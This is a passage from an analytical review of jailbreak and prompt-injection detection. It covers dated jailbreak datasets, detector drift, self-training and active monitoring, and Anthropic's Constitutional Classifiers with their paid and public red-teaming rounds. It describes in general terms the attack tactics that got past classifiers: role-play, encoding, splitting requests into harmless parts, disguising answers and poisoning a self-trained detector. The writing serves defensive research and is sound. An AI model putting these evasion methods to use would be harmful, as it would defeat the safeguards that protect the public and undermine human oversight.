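GPT-3.5 is old, but later work suggests that better generators alone haven't solved this. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found human text more varied than synthetic text, with no significant difference between small and large generators. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), GPT-4.5 and o4-mini differed more from human writers in their vocabulary patterns than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The effect on classifiers also persists. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*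 (2026) reports that adding human-labelled examples kept improving a classifier, up to the 400 tested, while the benefit of synthetic ones levelled off. By then human data was ahead by up to 5% in widely used languages and up to 10% in others.

Developers can deliberately add some variety to synthetic data. The hate speech that Zhang and colleagues generated using characters contained 25,129 different words in 5,000 texts, compared with 13,593 in 5,000 texts from an older synthetic dataset. But the variety of three-word phrases was only 3% higher, so the new texts may differ more in vocabulary than in how they are put together. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that carefully guided synthetic examples can be as useful as real ones when real data is scarce, as it often is for harmful prompts.

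Generated attacks can also vary in wording without varying in tactics, so a guard trained on a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak could still be unprepared for a different one.

Nobody in these comparisons or in Young's test rewrote a text after a classifier had caught it. Nasr and colleagues used both people and programs to break published defences that had also done well on static tests.

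## A ten-month record of real jailbreaks

Young's test compared old and new prompts at a single moment, so it couldn't measure how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Piet and colleagues measured this with dated jailbreaks, much as malware researchers had done with dated apps. Their dataset runs from February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels removed almost all of this increase. However, the people who wrote these jailbreaks weren't trying to beat the detector.

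### Real templates, simulated use

Each jailbreak in this dataset combines a harmful request with a template that gets the model to ignore its rules. People can reuse a template with other requests, so they share it online. The researchers believed most jailbreaks in circulation were reusable, so they left out jailbreaks that took several messages or worked for only one request.

About three-quarters of the examples come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of its data, from which the researchers recovered 76 suitable templates and a history of their votes. The votes show when a template was popular but not how often anyone used it, so the researchers simulated its use. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, with

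P(template i) = φᵢ ÷ (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ)

For each draw, they chose one of two kinds of user with equal probability. For a novice, who picks something well known, φᵢ is the template's net vote count. For an experienced user, who follows trends, φᵢ is the rate at which that count is rising. Negative values count as zero. Suppose there are only two templates, one with 300 net votes that gained two today and one with 100 that gained six. The novice has a 75% chance of picking the first, and the experienced user has a 75% chance of picking the second.

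This produced 3,000 examples from 74 templates, because two of the 76 were never used. The average template appears about 40 times, with a different request each time. A template enters the record only on the day its votes peaked, so the record omits the earlier period when few people knew about it. That period matters a lot to defenders, because a new jailbreak may work best before it becomes widely known.

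Another 900 or so jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection that *Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered from forums such as Reddit and Discord. These prompts have real dates, but many of the labels were wrong for this purpose. Piet and colleagues kept about a third of the 2,674 supposed jailbreaks, discarding role-play stories and other prompts that nobody could reuse. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. The researchers examined 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic answers and found another 54 jailbreaks.

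Most of the templates had a blank for the request. The researchers filled each blank with a different harmful request, mostly from existing safety datasets. Only about 3% of the jailbreaks contain a request that came with the original prompt. The paper's description of the dataset as real user interactions is generous, because although the templates are real, the researchers reconstructed most of the daily use and nearly all of the combinations of template and request.

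### Slow decay, measured roughly

The researchers built the detector by training a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to classify prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 98.0% of jailbreaks over the nine months after its training and 97.5% in the last of those months. At 0.1%, the figures were 95.8% and 94.5%.

This decay is much slower than in the Android malware experiments. One likely reason is that people kept revising old jailbreaks instead of inventing new ones. *Do Anything Now* found 28 accounts that had each worked on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The reconstruction also favours slow decay, because a popular template keeps reappearing for as long as people remember it.

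Some independent evidence also suggests that jailbreaks change slowly. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found that the complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed roughly stable over time. But the study identified jailbreak attempts by how toxic the messages were, which would count a plain insult and miss a politely worded jailbreak. A new template can also differ from a detector's training data without being more complex than an old one.

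The exact rate of decay is uncertain. If the examples were spread evenly, the last month had about 390 jailbreaks, and the detector missed about 21 of them. One or two popular templates could account for all of these misses. The researchers repeated the nine-month test with ten random seeds and reported a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points for the fixed detector. A false positive rate of 0.1% in the last month also means flagging only about two harmless prompts.

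A company would find it harder to hold the false positive rate at 0.1% because it has to choose a threshold using past traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the same threshold may produce a different false positive rate when harmless traffic changes. So a detector can get worse by blocking more ordinary users, even if it keeps catching the same share of attacks.

### Retraining with and without people

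The researchers then retrained the detector every week. In one version, it learned from the correct labels for all the prompts seen so far, as if people had checked every one. In the other, the previous week's detector supplied the labels, a method called self-training. Each new detector was tested only on the following week's prompts.

Both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the expected results at these rates for 1,000 jailbreaks among a million harmless prompts.

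| Detector | False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.1% | 958 | 42 | 1,000 | 48.9% |
| Retrained weekly, human labels | 0.1% | 997 | 3 | 1,000 | 49.9% |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 0.1% | 997 | 3 | 1,000 | 49.9% |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 1% | 998 | 2 | 10,000 | 9.1% |

Retraining cuts the number of missed jailbreaks from 42 to three, but half the prompts the classifier flags are still harmless. Raising the false positive rate to 1% catches one more jailbreak and blocks another 9,000 harmless prompts.

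The improvement also matters against a persistent attacker who knows nothing about the detector and tries one template after another. If the tries were independent, this attacker would need about 12 tries for an even chance of getting a template past the fixed detector in its last month, and about 230 for the retrained one. Real tries are not independent, and a template that gets past the detector still has to work on the chatbot.

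Self-training worked here, although it had quickly ruined a malware detector. Piet and colleagues attribute its success to how slowly the jailbreaks changed. Their fixed detector's confidence in new jailbreaks fell gradually, so a revised template usually still scored high enough to get the right label. The next version of the detector learned from that template and could then recognise a slightly more distant revision. This works only while each change is small, so a popular jailbreak unlike any before it could still cause the kind of failure seen with malware.

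### Where self-training broke down

The researchers tested these limits by starting with one week of labelled data instead of a month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught.

| Retraining | Own labels, 1% false positives | Human labels, 1% false positives | Own labels, 0.3% false positives | Human labels, 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
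| Weekly | 97.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 96.7% | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 96.3% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-training did worse than no retraining, and longer intervals between retraining made it worse still. At 0.3%, self-training helped somewhat when done weekly but not when done every two months. The self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1% at any threshold. With human labels, the short initial period and the long retraining intervals made almost no difference.

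Testing the starting detectors at the 1% setting would not have revealed the problem, because without self-training, the detectors trained on one week and one month of data both caught 98.0% of later jailbreaks. After weekly self-training, the one-week detector caught 97.5% and the one-month detector caught 99.8%. How well a detector labels unfamiliar prompts seems to matter more than its overall score, and a week of data probably contained too few templates for the detector to label such prompts well.

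Longer intervals between rounds of self-training did no harm when the detector started with a full month of data. In the last month of the record, the detector caught as many jailbreaks with monthly self-training as with weekly self-training.

Another experiment retrained the detector only on the prompts it was least certain about, to save computing time. Using the most uncertain half lowered the share caught from 99.8% to 97.8%, and using the most uncertain tenth lowered it to 96.8%. Both results were worse than the 98.0% caught without any retraining. Selecting uncertain items had worked well for malware, where the new labels came from outside the detector. Here the detector itself labeled the prompts it was most likely to get wrong, without easier ones to balance its mistakes.

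Smaller detectors had the same weakness. TinyLlama, about a third of the size of the main model, caught 93.5% without retraining, 94.6% with its own labels and 99.7% with human labels. The researchers also tested a version of the three-billion-parameter model in which they trained only a final classification layer. It caught 96.4% without retraining, 95.6% with its own labels and 99.9% with human labels. A company choosing a detector by its performance with human labels might see no reason to pay for the larger one.

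Most of these experiments were run only once, and a fixed detector's score could vary by two points between runs, so the half-point loss from self-training after a one-week start could be due to chance. The gap between self-training and human labels is more convincing because it appears at every interval and in both smaller detectors.

### Machine-made attacks on a detector trained on human ones

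Classifiers trained on machine-written attacks may fail against people, but Piet and colleagues also found a failure in the opposite direction. They used two automated attack methods that search for text to add to a request. One produces fairly readable text, and the other often produces nonsense. They combined this text with 50 harmful requests to make 2,800 prompts, and the test model gave a harmful answer to about three-quarters of them.

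The self-trained detector caught 10% of the successful attacks made by the first method and 14% of those made by the second. The change of method therefore reduced detection far more than nine months of ordinary drift did. Because this detector had learned from jailbreaks that people wrote, the result also makes it harder to blame synthetic data for every failure on unfamiliar attacks.

The low scores also suggest that the detector had learned a good deal about the templates themselves. Almost every jailbreak in its training data contained a harmful request that the researchers had added, so it could have learned to recognise only the requests. But then it would probably have caught more of the machine-made attacks, which contained harmful requests too, and it missed most of them.

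*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar drop for guard models, which blocked as few as 12% of attacks from methods missing from their training. The paper's own guard treats unfamiliar inputs as possible new jailbreaks and learns from them. It blocked 100% of the new attacks after a median of two updates, though its F1 score on the original kind of data was 85% afterwards. The attacks came from ten published methods and did not change in response to the updates.

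### Testing whether a template unlocks other requests

Self-training can't correct a mistake that the detector makes confidently. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. A reusable jailbreak template should also work with other harmful requests.

The system first uses OpenAI's moderation classifier to check whether the model's answer to a prompt was harmful. If so, a language model separates the template from the request, which it did correctly in 95% of test cases. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model that normally refuses such requests. The system flags the template if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

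The researchers count kinds of harm instead of harmful answers because some prompts produce the same kind of answer whatever the added request. If someone adds ten different requests to the end of a long violent story, the model may respond to each with another violent passage. Those ten harmful answers would contain only one kind of harm, so the system would correctly not label the story a reusable template.

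Active monitoring needs no training or human labels. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, but only 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector did better on ordinary jailbreaks, but active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two automated methods, and its performance did not decline over the ten months.

The system is less useful for blocking prompts automatically. Combining its verdicts with those of the self-trained detector raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. With 1,000 jailbreaks among a million harmless prompts, that means blocking another 1,000 harmless prompts to catch one more jailbreak. The system also acts only after a harmful answer has been given, so the first person to use a new jailbreak may already have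 what they wanted.

Active monitoring is more valuable as a source of labels, since jailbreakers don't report their successes the way email users report spam. It can find some of the attacks a detector misses without relying on that detector. In the experiments, 57% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed got a harmful answer, and active monitoring could catch three-quarters of those. Analysts could check its alarms and add the confirmed jailbreaks to the next training set. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in production that also monitors live traffic for new attacks and retrains when it confirms one.

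An attacker who knew about active monitoring could try to evade it too, for instance by getting the model to answer in a form that the moderation classifier doesn't recognise as harmful. The system also discards jailbreaks made for a single request, though one of these is enough for someone who wants a single dangerous answer.

Other researchers have tried to detect new attacks from changes across many prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the protected model's internal activity on recent attack prompts with its activity on attacks from each known method. The detector averages the evidence against each method over ten prompts. The method with the lowest average fits best, and the detector raises an alarm only if even that method explains the prompts poorly three times in a row. It detected 46% of unseen methods, and a version that used the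 whole history detected 65%. Adding either version to existing defences increased the share of successful jailbreaks flagged by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the detector assumes a stream made up of attacks, so somebody would first have to separate these from ordinary traffic.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitor mixed traffic, using a safety classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong and raising an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common. In a simulation with ten new categories of harm, the alarm went off every time, and repairs that left the classifier unchanged restored performance in 79 of 100 cases within a fixed labelling budget. The weakness is that the new material had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic before the alarm went off. In the example of 1,000 jailbreaks among a million harmless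 prompts, all jailbreaks together make up only 0.1% of traffic.

### What the decay rate means for synthetic training

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. That is true of the data, since the people who wrote jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to beat chatbots, not the detector. They adapted because companies kept training their models to resist known jailbreaks.

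The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% is therefore best read as a measure of ordinary drift. Attackers who could see the detector's decisions would probably make it fail sooner, and the results with automated attacks show how much a single change of method can hurt detection. If a detector learns from its own labels, attackers could also send it many harmful prompts that it wrongly passes as harmless, so that it learns to tolerate that style.

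The decay rate is even less informative about a classifier trained on synthetic data, because this detector started with real templates and human labels. A synthetic training set might omit some tactics already in use, so the classifier would miss more jailbreaks from the first day. Its miss rate could then rise faster or more slowly than this detector's. A generator that combines many known tactics might even produce more variety than one month of forum posts, which would better prepare the classifier for later revisions.

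A researcher could settle part of this with the same dataset by generating training examples using only tactics that were public by the end of the first month, training the same three-billion-parameter model on them, and testing it on the following nine months. The miss rate at the start would measure the gap between synthetic and real jailbreaks, and any later rise would measure drift. The test would not cover attackers who respond to the classifier.

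The experiments suggest caution about combining synthetic training with self-training. Self-training worked after a month of human-labelled data but failed after a week, so it depends on a starting detector that already labels new attacks well. If a classifier trained on synthetic attacks misses some human tactic, its own labels will miss it too, and a developer would need some labels from people, or from a system such as active monitoring, to discover the problem.

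### Newer attacks with dates

Jailbreaks from 2023 are old by AI standards, and newer collections differ too much to extend the same decay curve. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks, and attacks that worked on one model often failed on another. The study tested the models' own resistance, so it gives no miss rate for a detector.

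A much larger record covers prompt injections planted in web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 32,187 that a working browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. It keeps the attackers' wording and the date of each injection, so a researcher could train a detector on the early months and test it on the later ones.

The collection has a blind spot similar to self-training's. A page became a candidate only if the agent's existing classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. An injection that both missed would be absent from the data, so a new detector could score well without being tested on it.

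To measure how much adaptation helps real attacks succeed, the same researchers replayed injections from the collection against AI agents, then had a program revise each failed one using the agent's response. Injections that had originally worked on only a few percent of tasks succeeded in up to 95% of cases after revision, and averaged 79% across the agents.

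## Constitutional Classifiers: synthetic training and the first human tests

Early in 2025, Anthropic published a test that addressed the title question much more directly. It trained its Constitutional Classifiers on harmful examples written by language models, then people attacked the classifiers for money, changing tactics when they were blocked. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first round, which lasted two months, but one team found one in a one-week public round that February.

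### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues' constitution lists harmful and harmless topics. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, making and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on buying them. The harmless list is much longer. It includes everyday chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing. The classifier is supposed to let requests about those crimes through, and the chatbot's own training is supposed to make it refuse them.

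A language model without safety training turns both lists into requests and writes a harmful and a harmless answer to each. Another model removes any refusals, and further steps translate, paraphrase and disguise the requests and answers. The developers also add ordinary harmless text, which they collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

The developers also tried automated red teaming as a source of training data. A language model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlined an attack conversation in stages and then filled in each stage. Many of the attacks that drew a harmful answer had drifted from the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The developers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer, and balanced them with harmless questions about the same dangerous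 subjects. These attacks and questions together made up less than 2% of the training data when the developers used them at all.

People still influenced the training data by writing the rules and inventing most of the jailbreak styles, and the developers adjusted the training when they noticed weaknesses in early versions. Others have since adopted the method. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier whose constitution also lists the legitimate uses to protect.

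### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The input classifier is a language model that reads the user's prompt inside a template describing the task, then completes a sentence about whether the prompt was harmful. It also blocks any attempt to set up a code or cipher with the chatbot, even if the coded content is harmless. This is necessary because the output classifier receives only the answer, and a harmful answer in code can look like nonsense or small talk.

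The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to judge an unfinished answer. Its training examples carry one label each, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Let p_t be the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

L = λ × L_NTP + the sum of BCE(y, p_t) over t = 1, …, T

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it penalizes confident mistakes most. L_NTP is a language model's usual next-token prediction loss. Adding it, with weight λ, helps keep the classifier from overfitting.

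In use, a single score above the threshold ends the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores for four tokens would be 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The system stops at the second token, and the user never sees the other two, so their low scores make no difference. To reflect this in training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's own score, s_t, with the highest score so far:

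p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s₁, …, s_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the beginning would have made training unstable, because the classifier would have learned only from the highest-scoring token.

### Ten thousand machine-made attacks

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built attacks around ten questions about chemical weapons, combining techniques from published research and their own red teaming, and text transformations such as ciphers. They kept only prompts that got harmful answers from a model without safety training. In 5,681 of the attempts, they used techniques they had left out of the training data.

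Sharma and colleagues report a total of 10,000 synthetic prompts. Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of these prompts without the classifiers and to 4.4% with them. No single technique got answers to all ten questions. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

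An output classifier can also fail by stopping an answer too late. To check for this, the researchers cut off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it and examined the part the user would have seen. That part was harmful in 117 cases, about 1.2% of all attempts.

The fall to 4.4% is large, but the test was static, so nobody revised the attacks that failed. The classifiers' developers also assembled the attacks, and they appear to have used the same collection to set the blocking thresholds, choosing those that caught the most prompts within limits on false positives. Because there were only two thresholds to adjust, this tuning probably improved the result only slightly.

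The unfamiliar techniques also differed less from the output classifier's training data than from the input classifier's, because they changed the wording of prompts, which the output classifier never receives. The output classifier did better on answers to unfamiliar prompts than on answers to familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the unfamiliar techniques made Claude's answers worse, and that the poor answers looked more suspicious.

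The small rise in refusals is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, whose scientific questions are much harder. A company could therefore accept the overall rate and still lose research chemists as customers. At the same level of protection, larger classifiers blocked fewer of these questions, so part of the problem seems to be small models' limited ability in advanced chemistry.

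### Which parts of the synthetic data mattered

Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without parts of the data. In the clearest result, adding harmless examples generated from the constitution improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, even though the training set already included the contractors' harmless text.

Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch attacks because developers set the threshold by how much harmless text they are willing to block. Suppose a classifier was trained without harmless questions about household bleach and gives them a score of 0.7. The developers have to put the threshold above 0.7 to let those questions through, which also lets through every attack that scores below the threshold. Training on harmless questions about dangerous-sounding subjects lowers their scores, so the developers can lower the threshold and block more attacks.

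The researchers also removed each kind of harmless example in turn: everyday chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry, and everything else, such as gardening and essay writing. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and none was clearly the most damaging for both classifiers.

The classifiers improved substantially with more training data, and adding more kinds of rewriting generally helped too. Across five model sizes, larger classifiers caught more attacks, and the larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar techniques.

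Automated red teaming had mixed results. The researchers found that it improved the prototype that people later attacked, but they left it out of the classifiers for the automated test. In early experiments with those classifiers, the harmless questions that came with it were so close to the forbidden categories that they confused the classifier. A few near misses like these teach the classifier where the boundary is, but if the generator gets the boundary slightly wrong, the labels become unreliable near the boundary, where they matter most.

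All these comparisons used machine-made attacks, so they don't show which parts of the data help against people. They also don't show whether a classifier trained on human attacks would have done better or worse, because none of them replaced the synthetic attacks with the same number of human-written ones.

### Two months of paid attacks

For the human test, Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications in 2024 and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 800 people applied. Another Claude model graded most of the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Most of those invited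 had tried jailbreaking before.

The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built. After submitting a report, they learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could try once more. An answer passed if it scored, on a checklist of expected details, at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

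Sharma and colleagues estimated how many hours people spent by calibrating usage logs against the hours that 69 participants reported. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. The paper's abstract uses the cautious end of this range, over 3,000 hours, although people may have overstated their hours.

None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and the best participant reached six across all their reports. Only four reports had a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest.

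One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let the system show up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifier. That is fair when judging how well synthetic training works, though an attacker would have benefited just as much from a software error as from a classifier failure.

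Participants tried role-play, coded text, gradual escalation over several messages and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. In the most successful reports, they mainly either rephrased the question so that it no longer mentioned anything dangerous or drew out very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading had been easier to beat than the classifiers.

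### Why the two results can't be combined

The prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's own website. A quick reading of the paper may suggest that one system both withstood those attacks and rarely bothered ordinary users, but no such system had been tested.

| | System people attacked | System tested automatically |
|---|---|---|
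| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Content to block | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | 183 people over two months | 10,000 machine-made prompts |
| An answer counts as harmful if it has | At least half the score of an unguarded answer | About a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, and at least two |
| Ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 points more refused than without classifiers |
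| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attacks succeeded |

The refusal rate is the most important difference. A classifier that blocks nearly half of all conversations can catch many attacks just because it blocks so much, and it leaves people fewer harmless-looking ways to disguise a request. By itself, the human test shows that classifiers trained on synthetic data can resist skilled people when they are set too strictly for any company to use.

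Sharma and colleagues partly filled the gap by replaying a random tenth of the participants' prompts. Claude with its usual safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. The prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. A newer pair of classifiers, covering the same weapons but built from Haiku, let through even fewer harmful answers and refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic.

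This is encouraging, because the newer classifiers did better on human attacks with a small fraction of the refusals. But the people who wrote those prompts had adapted to the prototype, so replaying the prompts against a different classifier is another static test. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had targeted the newer version. Nasr and colleagues showed with published defences that the success rate can rise from low on other people's old attacks to very high when somebody attacks the defence directly.

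### The public demonstration

Anthropic opened a further version, which protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to everyone from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An automated grader immediately showed them whether they had passed.

Anthropic at first offered no money, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a complaint that the company was getting the community to do its work for nothing. On the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that an interface bug on the first day let some people advance without jailbreaking anything.

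According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people passed at least one level. They had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. In total, 13,960 users tried it and spent over 10,000 hours on it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. When The Decoder (2025) reported the first entrant to pass them all, no one had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the end, four entrants had passed every level, and one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's jailbreak was borderline universal, because the entrant had to feed it parts of an answer for the last question and change it considerably for some others. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic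 paid the four $55,000 in total.

The successful strategies included encoding text, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones and prompt injection. None of these was new. The training data contained known jailbreak styles, and the developers had specifically trained the input classifier to block encoded text. People apparently got through by finding versions and combinations of them that the generator hadn't covered, as the crowdworkers and contractors in earlier experiments had done.

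It is tempting to conclude that the prototype was stronger because it survived and the public version didn't. The numbers are too small for that. Suppose universal jailbreaks turned up at random, at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, in both tests. The chance that nobody would find one in the prototype's 4,720 hours is

e^(−4,720/3,700) = 28%

So the prototype could easily have survived by luck, even if it was no harder to beat. By the same reasoning, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours shows, with 95% confidence, only that one takes at least about 1,600 hours to find on average. The hours also varied in quality, and an expert may need far fewer of them than a beginner.

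The conditions also differed in ways that favoured the public attackers. They faced eight questions instead of ten and got a verdict after every attempt, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow an answer to find out whether it was right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, though it could normally investigate an account that kept triggering them, or update them after discovering a successful attack. On a real service, Anthropic might therefore have stopped an attack that took six days to develop, but only if it had noticed the attack in time.

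The automated grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one question. Regrading would have changed only 0.26% of results, and most people ran the grader again, so these errors probably had little effect on who won.

### Weapons questions and prize money

These tests covered a narrow subject. All ten questions in the prototype test were about weapons of mass destruction, although the call for applicants had also mentioned cybersecurity. Developers can list the forbidden steps for such weapons in some detail, and a useful answer has to include technical content that an output classifier can look for. Such a list would probably be harder to write for fraud or hacking, where the same text may be harmful or legitimate depending on who asks for it. Sharma and colleagues also tested only a chatbot with preset questions, and say that other uses remain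 an open question.

Another objection is that people who attack a system for $15,000 may give up sooner than people who want a weapon. Participants in the prototype test could earn part of the money for partial success, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. An answer could earn a reward with only half the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants had little reason to look for anything better. The researchers acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving red teams extra advantages because a real attacker might try much harder.

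Anthropic had done some of this by explaining the design and giving feedback, and participants didn't have to worry about being banned. These classifiers are also meant mainly to stop people who aren't experts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests hiring contractors skilled enough that their results set an upper limit on what a novice could do. This is reasonable if the novice has to find the jailbreak alone, but it fails if an expert finds one and posts it online, which is how most of the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' record spread.

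Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered a larger reward, up to $25,000, for a universal jailbreak of an updated system. In further paid testing, testers found universal jailbreaks of the design with separate input and output classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues then replaced. The larger rewards may have helped the testers succeed, but the attackers had also had more time to learn.

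### What should count as a success

The grades could be too high or too low. Under a checklist of expected details, an answer gets credit for mentioning the right terms, even if nobody could follow it. Sharma and colleagues read some of the highest-scoring answers and judged them much less useful than those from an unguarded model. If they are right, the prototype did better than its scores suggest.

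However, a jailbreak had to answer all ten questions to count as universal. Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his weblog that he was disappointed by this goal, since a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Under the paper's own definition, a universal jailbreak only has to work on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain. Nine reports had passing answers to at least seven of the ten. Whether seven is a vast majority is debatable, but with a slightly looser rule, the test could have found several universal jailbreaks instead of none.

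The argument for a strict rule is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best participant got full detail on six questions out of ten, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. The chance of completing a step is then

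0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing ten steps in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, with an unguarded model and 0.77¹⁰, or 7%, with the classifiers. For a 50-step process, the researchers estimate that the classifiers reduce the chance of success about 100,000-fold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one failure ends the whole attempt, and the researchers point out that people could recover from some errors by asking more questions. If the attacker gets a second, independent try at every step, the chance of completing each one rises from 77% to about 95%, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 7% to 58%, almost the same as with an unguarded model on the first try. Real second tries would help less than this, because they take time and materials and the same gap in the instructions may cause the same failure again. Still, Willison's point has some force,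 because a partial jailbreak can be very useful to someone patient enough to work around what it leaves out.

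## Constitutional Classifiers++: what attackers found and what was rebuilt

Further testing of Anthropic's first design, which used separate input and output classifiers, exposed two kinds of weakness. In one, an attacker splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless and has the chatbot put them back together. In the other, the attacker gets the chatbot to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

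Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks by government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers could read documentation of the safeguards, practise on models without safeguards and see the classifiers' scores. They found several universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic reports that one led it to restructure the safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

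### Why more examples would not have been enough

The disguised answers were a problem that no amount of training data could solve, because the output classifier never received the prompt. With unlimited examples, the best it could do is estimate

P(harmful | answer)

Suppose that 10,000 answers all read like the same kind of innocent text, and one of them is a disguised recipe for a weapon. The correct estimate for each is 0.0001, so a perfectly trained output classifier lets all 10,000 through. More synthetic data would only make it more certain of that number. A classifier that also reads the prompt estimates

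P(harmful | prompt, answer)
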